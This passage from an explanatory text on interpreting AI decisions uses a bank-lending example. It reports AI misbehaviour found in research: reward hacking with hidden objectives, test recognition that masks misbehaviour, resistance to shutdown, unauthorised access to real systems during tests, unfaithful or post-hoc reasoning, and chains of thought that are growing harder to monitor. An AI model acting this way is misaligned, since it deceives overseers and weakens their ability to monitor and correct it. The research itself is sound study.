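and subtracted 30r from the score. Normally r is 0 for everyone, because h has already detected the combination. If an auditor fixes h at 0, r becomes 1 for the refused applicant and her score stays at 30. The auditor would conclude that h played no part, although in the real decision it did all the work. Ablating both units would reveal this, but a network with 1,000 hidden units has 499,500 pairs to try, and the compensation may involve more than two. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, call this self-repair and list it among the main obstacles to understanding networks completely.

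### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are spread over many units, a researcher can try to recover the directions automatically. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of internal values x from the model under study and rebuilds it from a large set of directions dᵢ, using only a few at a time:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each fᵢ is the strength of one feature. In the method's simplest form, training makes this total as small as possible:

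‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures how far the rebuilt values x̂ are from the real ones. The second penalises activity, so that most features stay at 0 for any given input, and λ sets the balance between the two. Given many examples from the network with three concepts and two numbers, a sparse autoencoder with three features could find the three pairs. A person or another language model then names each feature from the texts that activate it most.

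No term in that total involves the model's output. A feature, like a successful probe, is therefore evidence that information is present, but the researcher still has to ablate or swap the feature to learn whether the model uses it. Naming a feature also risks the same mistake as calling h the "poor area" unit. And because the reconstruction is imperfect, x̂ may leave out the step that mattered.

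Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and were disappointed. They could lower the reconstruction error but couldn't say what a lower error would let anyone do. They expected classifiers built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but this turned out to be mostly false. They still consider sparse autoencoders good at finding things nobody thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a language model has facts about a person. For a known concept, they recommend collecting and studying examples of it.

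More recent work suggests that individual hidden units may be easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire studied an open language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations they studied each time the model ran, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Most units had a single role or one role that far outweighed the others. Given a short description of a unit, a language model could tell passages that activated the unit from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

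Telling such passages from random text is a fairly easy test, since a description like "mentions of Colorado" would pass even if the unit also had a rarer use. Tigges and colleagues found one such Colorado unit, which sometimes responded to tornadoes. They also acknowledge that some units really have several meanings. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single units detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor who knows what to look for and has labelled examples is therefore often better off with a probe.

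### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces the path from an input to an output. The lending model is small enough to draw one by hand for the refused applicant:

| From | To | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | h | +1 |
| Poor address | h | +1 |
| Constant | h | −1 |
| h | Score | −30 |
| Short history | Score | −10 |
| Adequate income | Score | +30 |
| Constant | Score | +40 |

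The contributions to h add up to 1, and those to the score add up to 30. SHAP had to use a convention to divide the hidden unit's 30 points between the history and the address. The graph doesn't have to divide them, because it shows both inputs feeding a single unit that subtracts the points.

Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, developed a way to make such graphs for language models. They train a set of features to reproduce the output of the model's layers of hidden units, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive, as in a sparse autoencoder. These features replace the hidden units in a stand-in model. For each prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the stand-in's internal values differ from the original model's. They also hold fixed the pattern of attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. Each contribution is then the strength of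 the earlier feature times the weight connecting it to the later one. A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so a program removes the minor ones. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20 percent. People then group the remaining features and name the groups.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for state capitals to produce the answer. It also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut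 as well as the two-step route.

The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that were not capitals. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised "Dallas, Austin" would be unlikely to produce the capital of California.

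The method can also expose deliberately hidden behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the programs that grade AI answers. One of these flaws was a preference for poems followed by a second poem about the task. Features related to the flaws were active whenever the model talked to a user, even about other subjects. Suppressing them cut the probability of the extra poem from about 48 percent to 12 percent.

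These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The stand-in also only roughly copies the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a stand-in for a small 18-layer model without corrections, its most likely next word matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts, which were chosen to exclude very easy predictions. Because the method holds attention fixed, its graphs don't explain why the model moved information from one word to another.

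Adding the corrections makes the outputs match exactly, but this is little evidence that they are computed in the same way. The lending model and the alternative network also have matching outputs, yet a graph drawn from one would be wrong about the other. Only experiments on the original model can show whether the graph is right about it, and some of these are not fully independent tests. Lindsey and colleagues explain that their procedure guarantees some of the changes it produces in the earlier layers, so they give most weight to whether the model's final answer changes as the graph predicts.

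### Editing the directions for race and gender

A researcher who already suspects that a particular concept affects a model's decisions can test for it without a complete graph. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether race and gender affected how language models screened résumés. They gave each model matched applications that signalled different demographics, along with one of four instructions to avoid bias.

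In a simple version of the task, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of black over white candidates and women over men. With details about Meta, Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought it back. Removing phrases that praised diversity from Meta's description left gaps of similar size.

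The researchers could change the internal values of four open models. At each layer, they calculated the average values for prompts about black people and for prompts about white people, and subtracted one from the other to get a direction for race. They adjusted this for how much each value normally varies and scaled it to length 1, giving u. Then they found the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along u, and moved every list of internal values v to that midpoint:

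v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of v along the race direction. If white-associated prompts averaged 3 and black-associated prompts averaged 1, every word of every résumé would now have position 2. They did the same for gender, at every word and every layer.

This reduced the gaps to below 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 in all of them. The directions came from a separate set of artificial prompts, so the edit was not fitted to the résumés. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college, such as the historically black Howard University or the mostly white Georgetown University. Together, these results of editing the models are good evidence that the gaps depended on the directions, whereas a probe could have shown only that the models represented race.

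The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by less than half a point for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small, 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. An earlier attempt, which set the position along each direction to 0, damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers. The study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts typically lacked the detailed job descriptions that real employers use.

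Applied to the lending model, the same edit can also remove useful information. In the earlier population, everyone had an adequate income, and h was 1 for 30 percent of black applicants and 10 percent of white ones. The midpoint between the group averages is 0.2. Because the model has only one hidden unit, the edit sets h to 0.2 for everybody, which lowers every score by 6 points. The refused applicant now scores 54 and gets the loan, as does everyone else with an adequate income, so the racial gap disappears. But the model can no longer detect a short history combined with a poor address. If people with both really did default more often, the bank has lost that information too, because a direction that separates two groups may carry anything that differs between them.

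### Full reverse engineering or narrower questions

The attribution-graph researchers eventually wanted to reverse engineer language models, which means working out how all the parts produce the behaviour. The main attraction is that a complete account could rule things out. Someone who understood every route to a refusal, rather than just some, could tell a court that none of them involved race. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that this was far off. They wrote that finding no problem in a model with their methods would be only very modest evidence that it was safe, because there was a good chance they had missed one.

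In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. They were disappointed by the progress, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that write long chains of reasoning and use other software. Models had also begun to behave in ways that urgently needed explaining. The team now chooses a practical problem and a measurable task that tracks progress on it, then tries the simplest methods first.

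Their main example was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0 percent of the company's existing alignment tests but had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with recognising a test, then subtracted it from the model's internal values. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Nanda and colleagues caution that it is hard to be sure such a change reveals what the model would do outside a test, since the edit itself could cause misbehaviour. They also used narrower methods to study why models sometimes resisted being shut down, and checked their explanation by finding a minimal change to the prompt that would predictably alter the behaviour.

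One reader objected to this change in a reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that judging research by its expected usefulness within ten years steers people away from deep discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be used. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Nanda and colleagues don't think ambitious work should stop. They regard it as one bet among several and want to judge it by what it lets people do. Goodfire's findings on individual hidden units, published almost a year later, make ambitious work look somewhat more likely to succeed than it did in 2025, since researchers may have less to untangle than they had feared.

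Anthropic's team has nevertheless moved in the same direction. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had historically focused mainly on complete understanding, and that it now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer faults. Another is that Anthropic increasingly has to explain particular incidents after they happen.

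In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times, after a mistake in an outside firm's test environment gave them internet access. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during another test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published while the company was still analysing the incidents in depth, attributed them to poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that his team has put a lot of work into them.

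Investigating an incident is a narrower task than fully reverse engineering a network. Investigators have a record of one action, so they can look for the internal signals that preceded it and test whether changing those signals would have changed the action. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked in a similar way before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions they generated indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test when its output didn't mention this, and they checked this finding with other methods.

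## Asking a language model for its reasons

If the bank used a language model to judge applications, anyone could ask it why it had refused someone. They could also read its chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. The model's explanation and its chain of thought are both in ordinary sentences, and neither requires a baseline or access to hidden units.

A model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text, by repeatedly calculating which words are likely to come next. This procedure does not require the model to consult a record of how it reached the decision. Training can make matters worse, because people who rate a model's answers without seeing inside it can only reward explanations that sound right.

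Unlike an explanation requested afterwards, a chain of thought can influence the decision, because the model writes it before the answer and reads it while continuing. But training can make it less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In a small experimental training run that put pressure on the reasoning text, the model increasingly exploited flaws in the scoring, and the share of these exploits it left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run in which the scoring had no access to the reasoning, that share stayed about the same.

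### Causing the answer and leaving things out

Suppose the bank's language model makes the same decisions as the lending model. It writes of the refused applicant: "Her income is adequate, but her credit history is short. That is too risky, so refuse." An auditor should ask whether these sentences caused the refusal and whether they mention everything that did.

The answers can differ. Her address might have led the model to write "too risky", which then led to the refusal. The written steps would have caused the decision but left out the address. Or the model might correctly list her income, history and address after its internal calculations had already determined the refusal. That text would be complete, but deleting it would not change the decision.

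### Planting a hint

To test whether a model's stated reasoning omits something that influenced its answer, researchers use a matched-pair test. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of whether language models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. The prompts contained biases, such as worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). These biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the biases.

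Their models had no special training in long reasoning. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models that had such training, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

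*Lie to Me* (Young, March 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of these where the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

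How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. For hints that appealed to consistency, the rate was only 35.5 percent. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young thinks the models were suppressing what they had recognised. Final answers are also shorter, so some of the difference may be ordinary summarising. An applicant who sees only the final answer will miss most of these acknowledgements.

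The percentages are inexact because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A planted hint is also unusually easy for a model to name. A model that mentions a professor's opinion may still fail to mention that an applicant's neighbourhood influenced its decision, when nobody pointed the neighbourhood out to it.

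### Removing or corrupting a step

Researchers can test whether the written steps cause the answer by removing parts of the text, much as ablation removes hidden units. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. They also tried each sentence alone and counted how often it was enough to recover the answer. The table shows some of their results as percentages.

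| Model | Task | Removing one sentence changed the answer | One sentence alone was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Is a film review positive? | 0.1 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | School maths | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | School maths | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | School maths | 92.5 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | School maths | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Reasoning can be useful even when the figure in the third column is low. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2 percent of the maths problems when it had to answer directly and 96 percent when it could write out its reasoning. It needed to write something, but hardly any particular sentence was essential. If either of two sentences would be enough without the other, both will look unimportant in this test, a weakness it shares with removing inputs one at a time.

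Asking for better explanations barely helped. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, the share of sentences that mattered rose from 14.1 to 15.4 percent. Conflicting evidence had a larger effect. On artificial reviews that praised one thing and criticised another, three models that had mostly ignored single sentences changed their answers 28 to 35 percent of the time. Loan applications often contain such conflicts.

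In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (September 2026) made a step wrong instead of removing it. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school maths, 22.3 percent on the MMLU knowledge test and 40.9 percent on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy on the three was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 percent, so it followed its written steps more closely on the tasks it found harder.

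The first comparison was not quite fair, because the maths errors were wrong numbers and the other errors were false statements. The researchers therefore tested the missing combinations. False statements misled the model in only 6.5 percent of cases on school maths, and wrong numbers misled it in 64.5 percent of cases on hard arithmetic, so the difficulty of the task mattered more than the type of error.

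It is harder to tell whether a model that recovered had ignored the bad step or had noticed the error and corrected it. An AI judge classified between 4.0 and 89.2 percent of the recoveries as "ignored", depending on the wording of its instructions. A recovery also doesn't prove that the original step was unused, since a model may use a correct step when it has one and recompute it when it doesn't. The same problem arises when hidden units compensate for an ablated one.

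Basu and Chakraborty found that DeepSeek-R1 models depended heavily on individual sentences in their reasoning, whereas Jia and Mu found that a smaller model from the same family usually resisted corrupted sentences. This apparent conflict may arise because training in long reasoning teaches models to check their work, and Jia and Mu's model could keep writing after the error and correct it.

### Editing the states behind a step

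Changing the text also shows only that the model responds to what it reads. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) instead used activation patching on the words of a written step and predicted the new answer in advance.

The researchers used chains of invented facts, which no model could have memorised. In a simplified example, the prompt states that Brell's tutor is Zorp, that Zorp's rival is Mavin, and that Tulk's rival is Fenn. When asked for the rival of Brell's tutor, the model writes "Zorp" as its first step and answers "Mavin". They then replace the internal values for "Zorp" with those from a run in which Brell's tutor is Tulk. If the model uses the written step to reach its answer, the answer should become "Fenn". Any other change could mean that the edit merely disrupted the model.

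For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the edit moved the answer to the predicted target in 76.9 percent of cases, compared with 11.3 percent for the same edit at a random position. Changing the internal values for the underlying fact in the prompt moved it in 83 percent, which is probably close to the most that any such edit could achieve. On this task, then, most of the written steps carried information into the answer.

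Editing the text gave a higher figure, 88.2 percent. In 111 cases only the text edit produced the predicted answer, and in 14 cases only the internal edit did. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that tests based on editing text overstate how much the steps matter. But the internal figure could be too low, because they replaced the values at one layer, and information about the original step might still reach later words from earlier layers.

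Qwen3-4B's result hardly changed as the chains grew from two facts to six. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B's result fell from 68.4 to 29.7 percent, the opposite of what Jia and Mu's results might suggest. Lengthening one kind of problem is different from moving to a harder subject, and it seems too early to state a general rule about difficulty.

Researchers can also look inside the model for factors that its stated reasons omit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Removing these features from the direct run lowered the probability of its answer much more than removing the same number of other features. Some of the features that affected the answer had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

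### The addition example

In the same 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that traced the Dallas question, Lindsey and colleagues found a clear mismatch between how the model added two numbers and how it said it did. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. The attribution graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the sum, and the other found its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. When they asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, as taught in schools.

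The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing sums during training. The school method also gives 95, so checking the arithmetic in the explanation would not have revealed that the model used a different method from the one it described. But the model had answered without writing any steps, and a model that writes out the carrying before it answers might use that carrying to get the answer.

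Written working can also be misleading. In another case from the same study, the researchers asked for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which the model couldn't compute internally, and mentioned that their own answer was 4. The model wrote down a value for the cosine as if it had calculated it. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from 4 to find a value that would give that answer.

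### Whether models can observe their own states

A model may still be able to report what is happening inside it. Conversation alone can't show whether it does, because a model can write a convincing description of its internal states without observing them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore created states whose content he knew. He added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activations while it was running, then asked the model whether it noticed anything.

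Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread'* (2026) reports that Claude Opus noticed and named the concept about one time in five, with no false alarms in 100 trials in which Lindsey added no concept. That is far better than guessing, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

A model's account of itself may also understate what it detects. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) found that a 32-billion-weight Qwen model wrote that nobody had added a concept, while its intermediate layers showed clear signs of detecting one. Adding accurate information about AI introspection to the prompt raised the model's detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 percent and its false alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

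In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that this is introspection. They argue that a proper test of introspection must be impossible to pass using only the input. When they re-examined an earlier experiment in which models had to predict labels based on their own hidden states, classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. In tests of tampering, models could not reliably distinguish a change to their internal values from a change to the text, so the models may have noticed that something was odd without observing their own states.

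In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated these experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". He thinks other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection, and that companies with access to the most capable models should now have to show that those models are different.

Even real introspection might cover only part of what happens inside a model. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that Claude can report when asked. Claude is less able to report its other patterns. If an applicant's address affected a decision only through those other patterns, asking the model about it might reveal nothing. Noticing a pattern linked to "bread" is also much easier than knowing which of many influences produced a refusal.

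### Newer models write less of it down

A chain of thought is most useful to an auditor when the model cannot solve the problem without it. Models need one for fewer and fewer problems, which is partly why Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the forum post *astra is hard to monitor*, similarly reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

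The trend seems to be a by-product of making models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) linked better unwritten reasoning to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity, which means better prediction of text. It also found that a model can get better at controlling what its chain of thought contains through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, or through training on text written by other models. The researchers expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the blogger draganover wants every leading company to publish the relationship between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute has reached a similar view from its own tests, and warns in *How AI systems are becoming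 harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people oversee these systems are weakening.

Deciding a loan application is fairly easy for a current model, so if Jia and Mu's results apply here, the written steps would often not determine the decision.

Training might reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) rewarded models for reasoning that carried more information about their own output. Earlier training had made the chains of thought of three models less informative, and the reward helped in all three. It needed no judge to decide which reasoning sounded good. But reasoning can predict an answer without causing it. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes training models to describe their own behaviour accurately, for example by stating which of two requests they would refuse. This suits claims about what an output depends on,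 because a program can submit both requests and check.

### People misreport their reasons too

One objection is that these tests hold models to a standard that people don't meet. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

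Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation don't observe what caused their choice. They give a reason their culture considers plausible, much as Claude gave the school method for addition. A loan officer might likewise sincerely blame the applicant's credit history for a rejection that had another cause.

The bank can, however, test a model in ways it can't test a loan officer. It can resubmit the same form a thousand times, changing only the address, and the model will not remember earlier versions the way a loan officer would. It can also delete sentences from the model's reasoning or edit the model's internal values to see whether the decision changes. The bank can therefore treat the model's explanation as a hypothesis to test, even if the explanation is weak evidence by itself.

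On the other hand, people can be held accountable for the reasons they give. A court can question the loan officer under oath and compare his reasons with his other decisions, and he can lose his job for lying. His colleagues will also expect him to apply the same reason to the next applicant. A model faces no such consequences, and it may give a different reason when someone rephrases the question. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability.

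Accountability mainly discourages lying, though, and the shoppers were not lying. Threatening them with dismissal would not have helped them notice the effect of position. Accountability would do more good if applied to the bank, which can run the tests and be made to answer for an explanation it passes on. Being able to test the model helps the applicant only if someone with access has done so.

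## Simplifying and reading an evolved program

If the bank had evolved its lending model with genetic programming, it could read the model directly instead of generating explanations of its decisions. The program would consist of named inputs, numbers and familiar operations, such as adding two values or taking the larger one. But evolved programs are often long and hard to follow.

### Why evolved programs grow

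Bloat is the growth of an evolved program through code that adds little or nothing to its behaviour. In *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) describe early researchers' bafflement at finding that, after enough generations, the overwhelming majority of the code did nothing. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which could all be true at once.

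One reason evolved programs contain useless code is that crossover moves whole pieces of a program, and a piece that raises fitness may have a useless fragment attached. Offspring that inherit the useful part get the fragment too. Walter Tackett showed in 1994 that this happens in genetic programming.

Long versions of a program also outnumber short ones. An evolved form of the lending model might be:

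Score = 40 + 30I − 10T − 30 min(T, A)

The function "min" takes the smaller of two numbers, so min(T, A) is 1 only for applicants with both problems, like the hidden unit h. Written as a tree, the formula has 15 nodes, counting every number, input and operation. Adding X − X to the value at any node, where X is one of the three inputs, changes nobody's score. There are 45 ways to do this once, which adds four nodes, and more than a thousand ways to do it twice. When a search stops finding better programs, it drifts among equally good ones, and most of those are long. William Langdon and Riccardo Poli proposed this explanation in 1998.

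Padding may also protect a program from harmful recombination. Suppose the formula gains the term (A − A)I. Since A − A is always zero, crossover can replace that I with anything without changing the program's score. Crossover and mutation do harm more often than good, so a program with many such places is more likely to have offspring as good as itself, though it is also harder to improve.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour one explanation. Tackett found that programs grew faster when selection was stronger, and that there was no bloat when the search ignored fitness, but all three explanations depend on selection. Banzhaf and Bakurov expected crossover to cause more bloat than mutation, but their trees grew larger in the runs that relied mostly on mutation. They suggest that mutation was more destructive than crossover, which would fit the idea of protection.

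### Finding the part that matters

In genetic programming, the genotype is the structure that evolution alters, and the phenotype is the part that affects the output. With the term (A − A)I added, the lending formula has a genotype of 21 nodes and a phenotype of 15. Someone explaining a decision needs only the phenotype, but has to find it inside the larger tree.

Banzhaf and Bakurov do this by comparing subtrees. A subtree is a single number or input, or an operation together with everything it acts on. Their procedure has five steps:

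1. Run the program on every training case and record what each subtree outputs.
2. Compare the recorded outputs of every pair of subtrees.
3. List the pairs that agree on every training case, allowing for rounding.
4. Take the largest subtree on the list and replace it with the smallest one that has the same outputs.
5. Cross the replaced subtree off the list, along with everything inside it, and go back to step 4 until the list is empty.

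Suppose that evolution has padded the lending formula further, to 29 nodes:

Score = (40 + (A − A)I) + 30 max(I, IA) − 10T max(T, A) − 30 min(T, A)

If the training cases include all eight possible applicants, the procedure makes three replacements.

| Subtree | Its output for the eight applicants | Replacement | Nodes left in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 + (A − A)I | always 40 | 40 | 23 |
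| max(I, IA) | always the same as I | I | 19 |
| T max(T, A) | always the same as T | T | 15 |

This leaves the original 15-node formula. Ordinary algebra would have removed A − A but not the other padding, because max(I, IA) equals I only when the inputs are limited to 0 and 1.

Banzhaf and Bakurov tested the procedure on five real datasets covering Boston house prices, drug absorption, the heating of buildings, and the slump and strength of concrete. They evolved populations of 100 trees for 100 generations without limiting the trees' depth. Averaged over the datasets, the simplified trees were two to three times shorter than the originals.

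They also tried a looser version, which treats two subtrees as equal if their outputs are close. This made the trees 10 to 20 times shorter. It improved the average tree in the population but made the best trees worse, and a bank would want to use the best one. The coarser settings reduced one tree that predicted concrete slump to a single node, which Banzhaf and Bakurov considered of little use.

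The lending formula shows how a small average error can ruin an explanation. If the procedure allowed an average difference of 7.5 points over the eight applicants, it could replace the whole formula with 40 + 30I − 10T. Only one decision would change, because the refused applicant, (1,1,1), would score 60 and get the loan. But the shorter formula leaves out the combination that caused her refusal.

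### Deleting code that only looks useless

Even the exact version of the procedure compares outputs only on the training cases. Suppose the evolved formula also contains this term:

25(1 − I)TA

The term adds 25 points only for an applicant with an inadequate income, a short history and a poor address. If no training case has I = 0, T = 1 and A = 1, the term outputs 0 for every training case, and the procedure deletes it. If such an applicant applies later, the original program gives him 25 points and the simplified one gives him 0. Both programs refuse him, but if the term had added 60 points, the original would have approved him.

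Symbolic regression is the search for formulas that fit data. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes a related method with the same limitation. The method gives each subtree a code based on its outputs, then replaces it with the smallest known subtree that has the same code. The result is not always algebraically equivalent to the original and may only approximate it.

The data gave no support for the deleted term, which never affected a fitness score, so removing it could well improve the program. The problem arises if the bank keeps running the original while using the simplified formula to explain its decisions. The bank can avoid this by adopting the simplified formula as its model and testing it afresh. If it wants to keep the original, it should at least compare the two on invented applicants unlike any in the training data.

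### Dissecting an evolved search algorithm

Removing useless code may still leave a program whose method isn't obvious. Wolfson, Zakov and colleagues, in *Have Your Spaghetti and Eat it Too*, evolved programs to find a given number in a sorted list. Each program could take only as many steps as it takes to keep halving the list down to one item, or ten steps for a list of 1,000. In 35 of 50 runs, the search produced a program that made no errors on lists of up to 5,000 numbers, although the training lists had at most 100. These programs had between 42 and 244 nodes.

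The researchers cut one of them by hand from 50 nodes to 14 and recognised binary search, a standard method that checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the number, and repeats. One instruction looked wrong because it sometimes sent the program to the upper end of the remaining stretch instead of the middle. It handles the case where only two positions remain, say 4 and 5. Their midpoint, rounded down, is 4, so a program that used only midpoints could never return position 5.

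To compare all 35 programs, the researchers used tools from bioinformatics. A stretch of DNA that many species share is more likely to do something important, and they reasoned that the same should be true of code that appears in many independently evolved programs. They measured the edit distance between pieces of code, which is the total weight of the changes needed to turn one into the other, and weighted each change by how much it was likely to affect behaviour. A distance of 0 meant that two pieces did the same thing, and 1 meant that there was no sign of similarity. A clustering program then grouped pieces from different programs that were within 0.3 of each other.

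One group contained code that discards the upper half of the list when the number must be in the lower half, an obvious part of binary search. Another contained code for when only two positions remain, and the researchers worked out its purpose only on closer inspection. The method also put a convoluted 41-node piece next to a 20-node piece that did the same job, which made the longer one much easier to understand.

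Each of these groups contained pieces from six or seven of the 35 programs. But a common piece of code may do nothing in a particular program. Two of the pieces in the group for two remaining positions were in code that never ran, possibly because crossover had copied them from programs that did use them. To learn whether a piece matters in a particular program, an auditor has to delete it and run the program again, which is similar to ablating a hidden unit in a neural network.

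### Describing a formula in words

A language model can translate an evolved formula into sentences. In *EvoSpeak*, Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) used ChatGPT to do this for formulas that schedule jobs on factory machines. They gave it several evolved formulas with the meaning of each input, and asked it to describe any patterns and write new formulas to start another search. The method is meant to make evolution easier to understand, but ChatGPT's formulas tended to use more inputs than the random ones that normally start a search, so the starting formulas can take longer to read.

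One of their published examples shows why the descriptions need checking. ChatGPT listed a formula under scheduling by slack and due date, and said it used slack, which is the time to spare before a job is due. The formula contains transport time, processing times, two measures of the queue and the number of operations remaining, but neither slack nor the due date. ChatGPT described another formula as balancing waiting time, job weight and remaining work, without mentioning that the formula multiplies one of its parts by a queue's length minus that same length, which is always zero.

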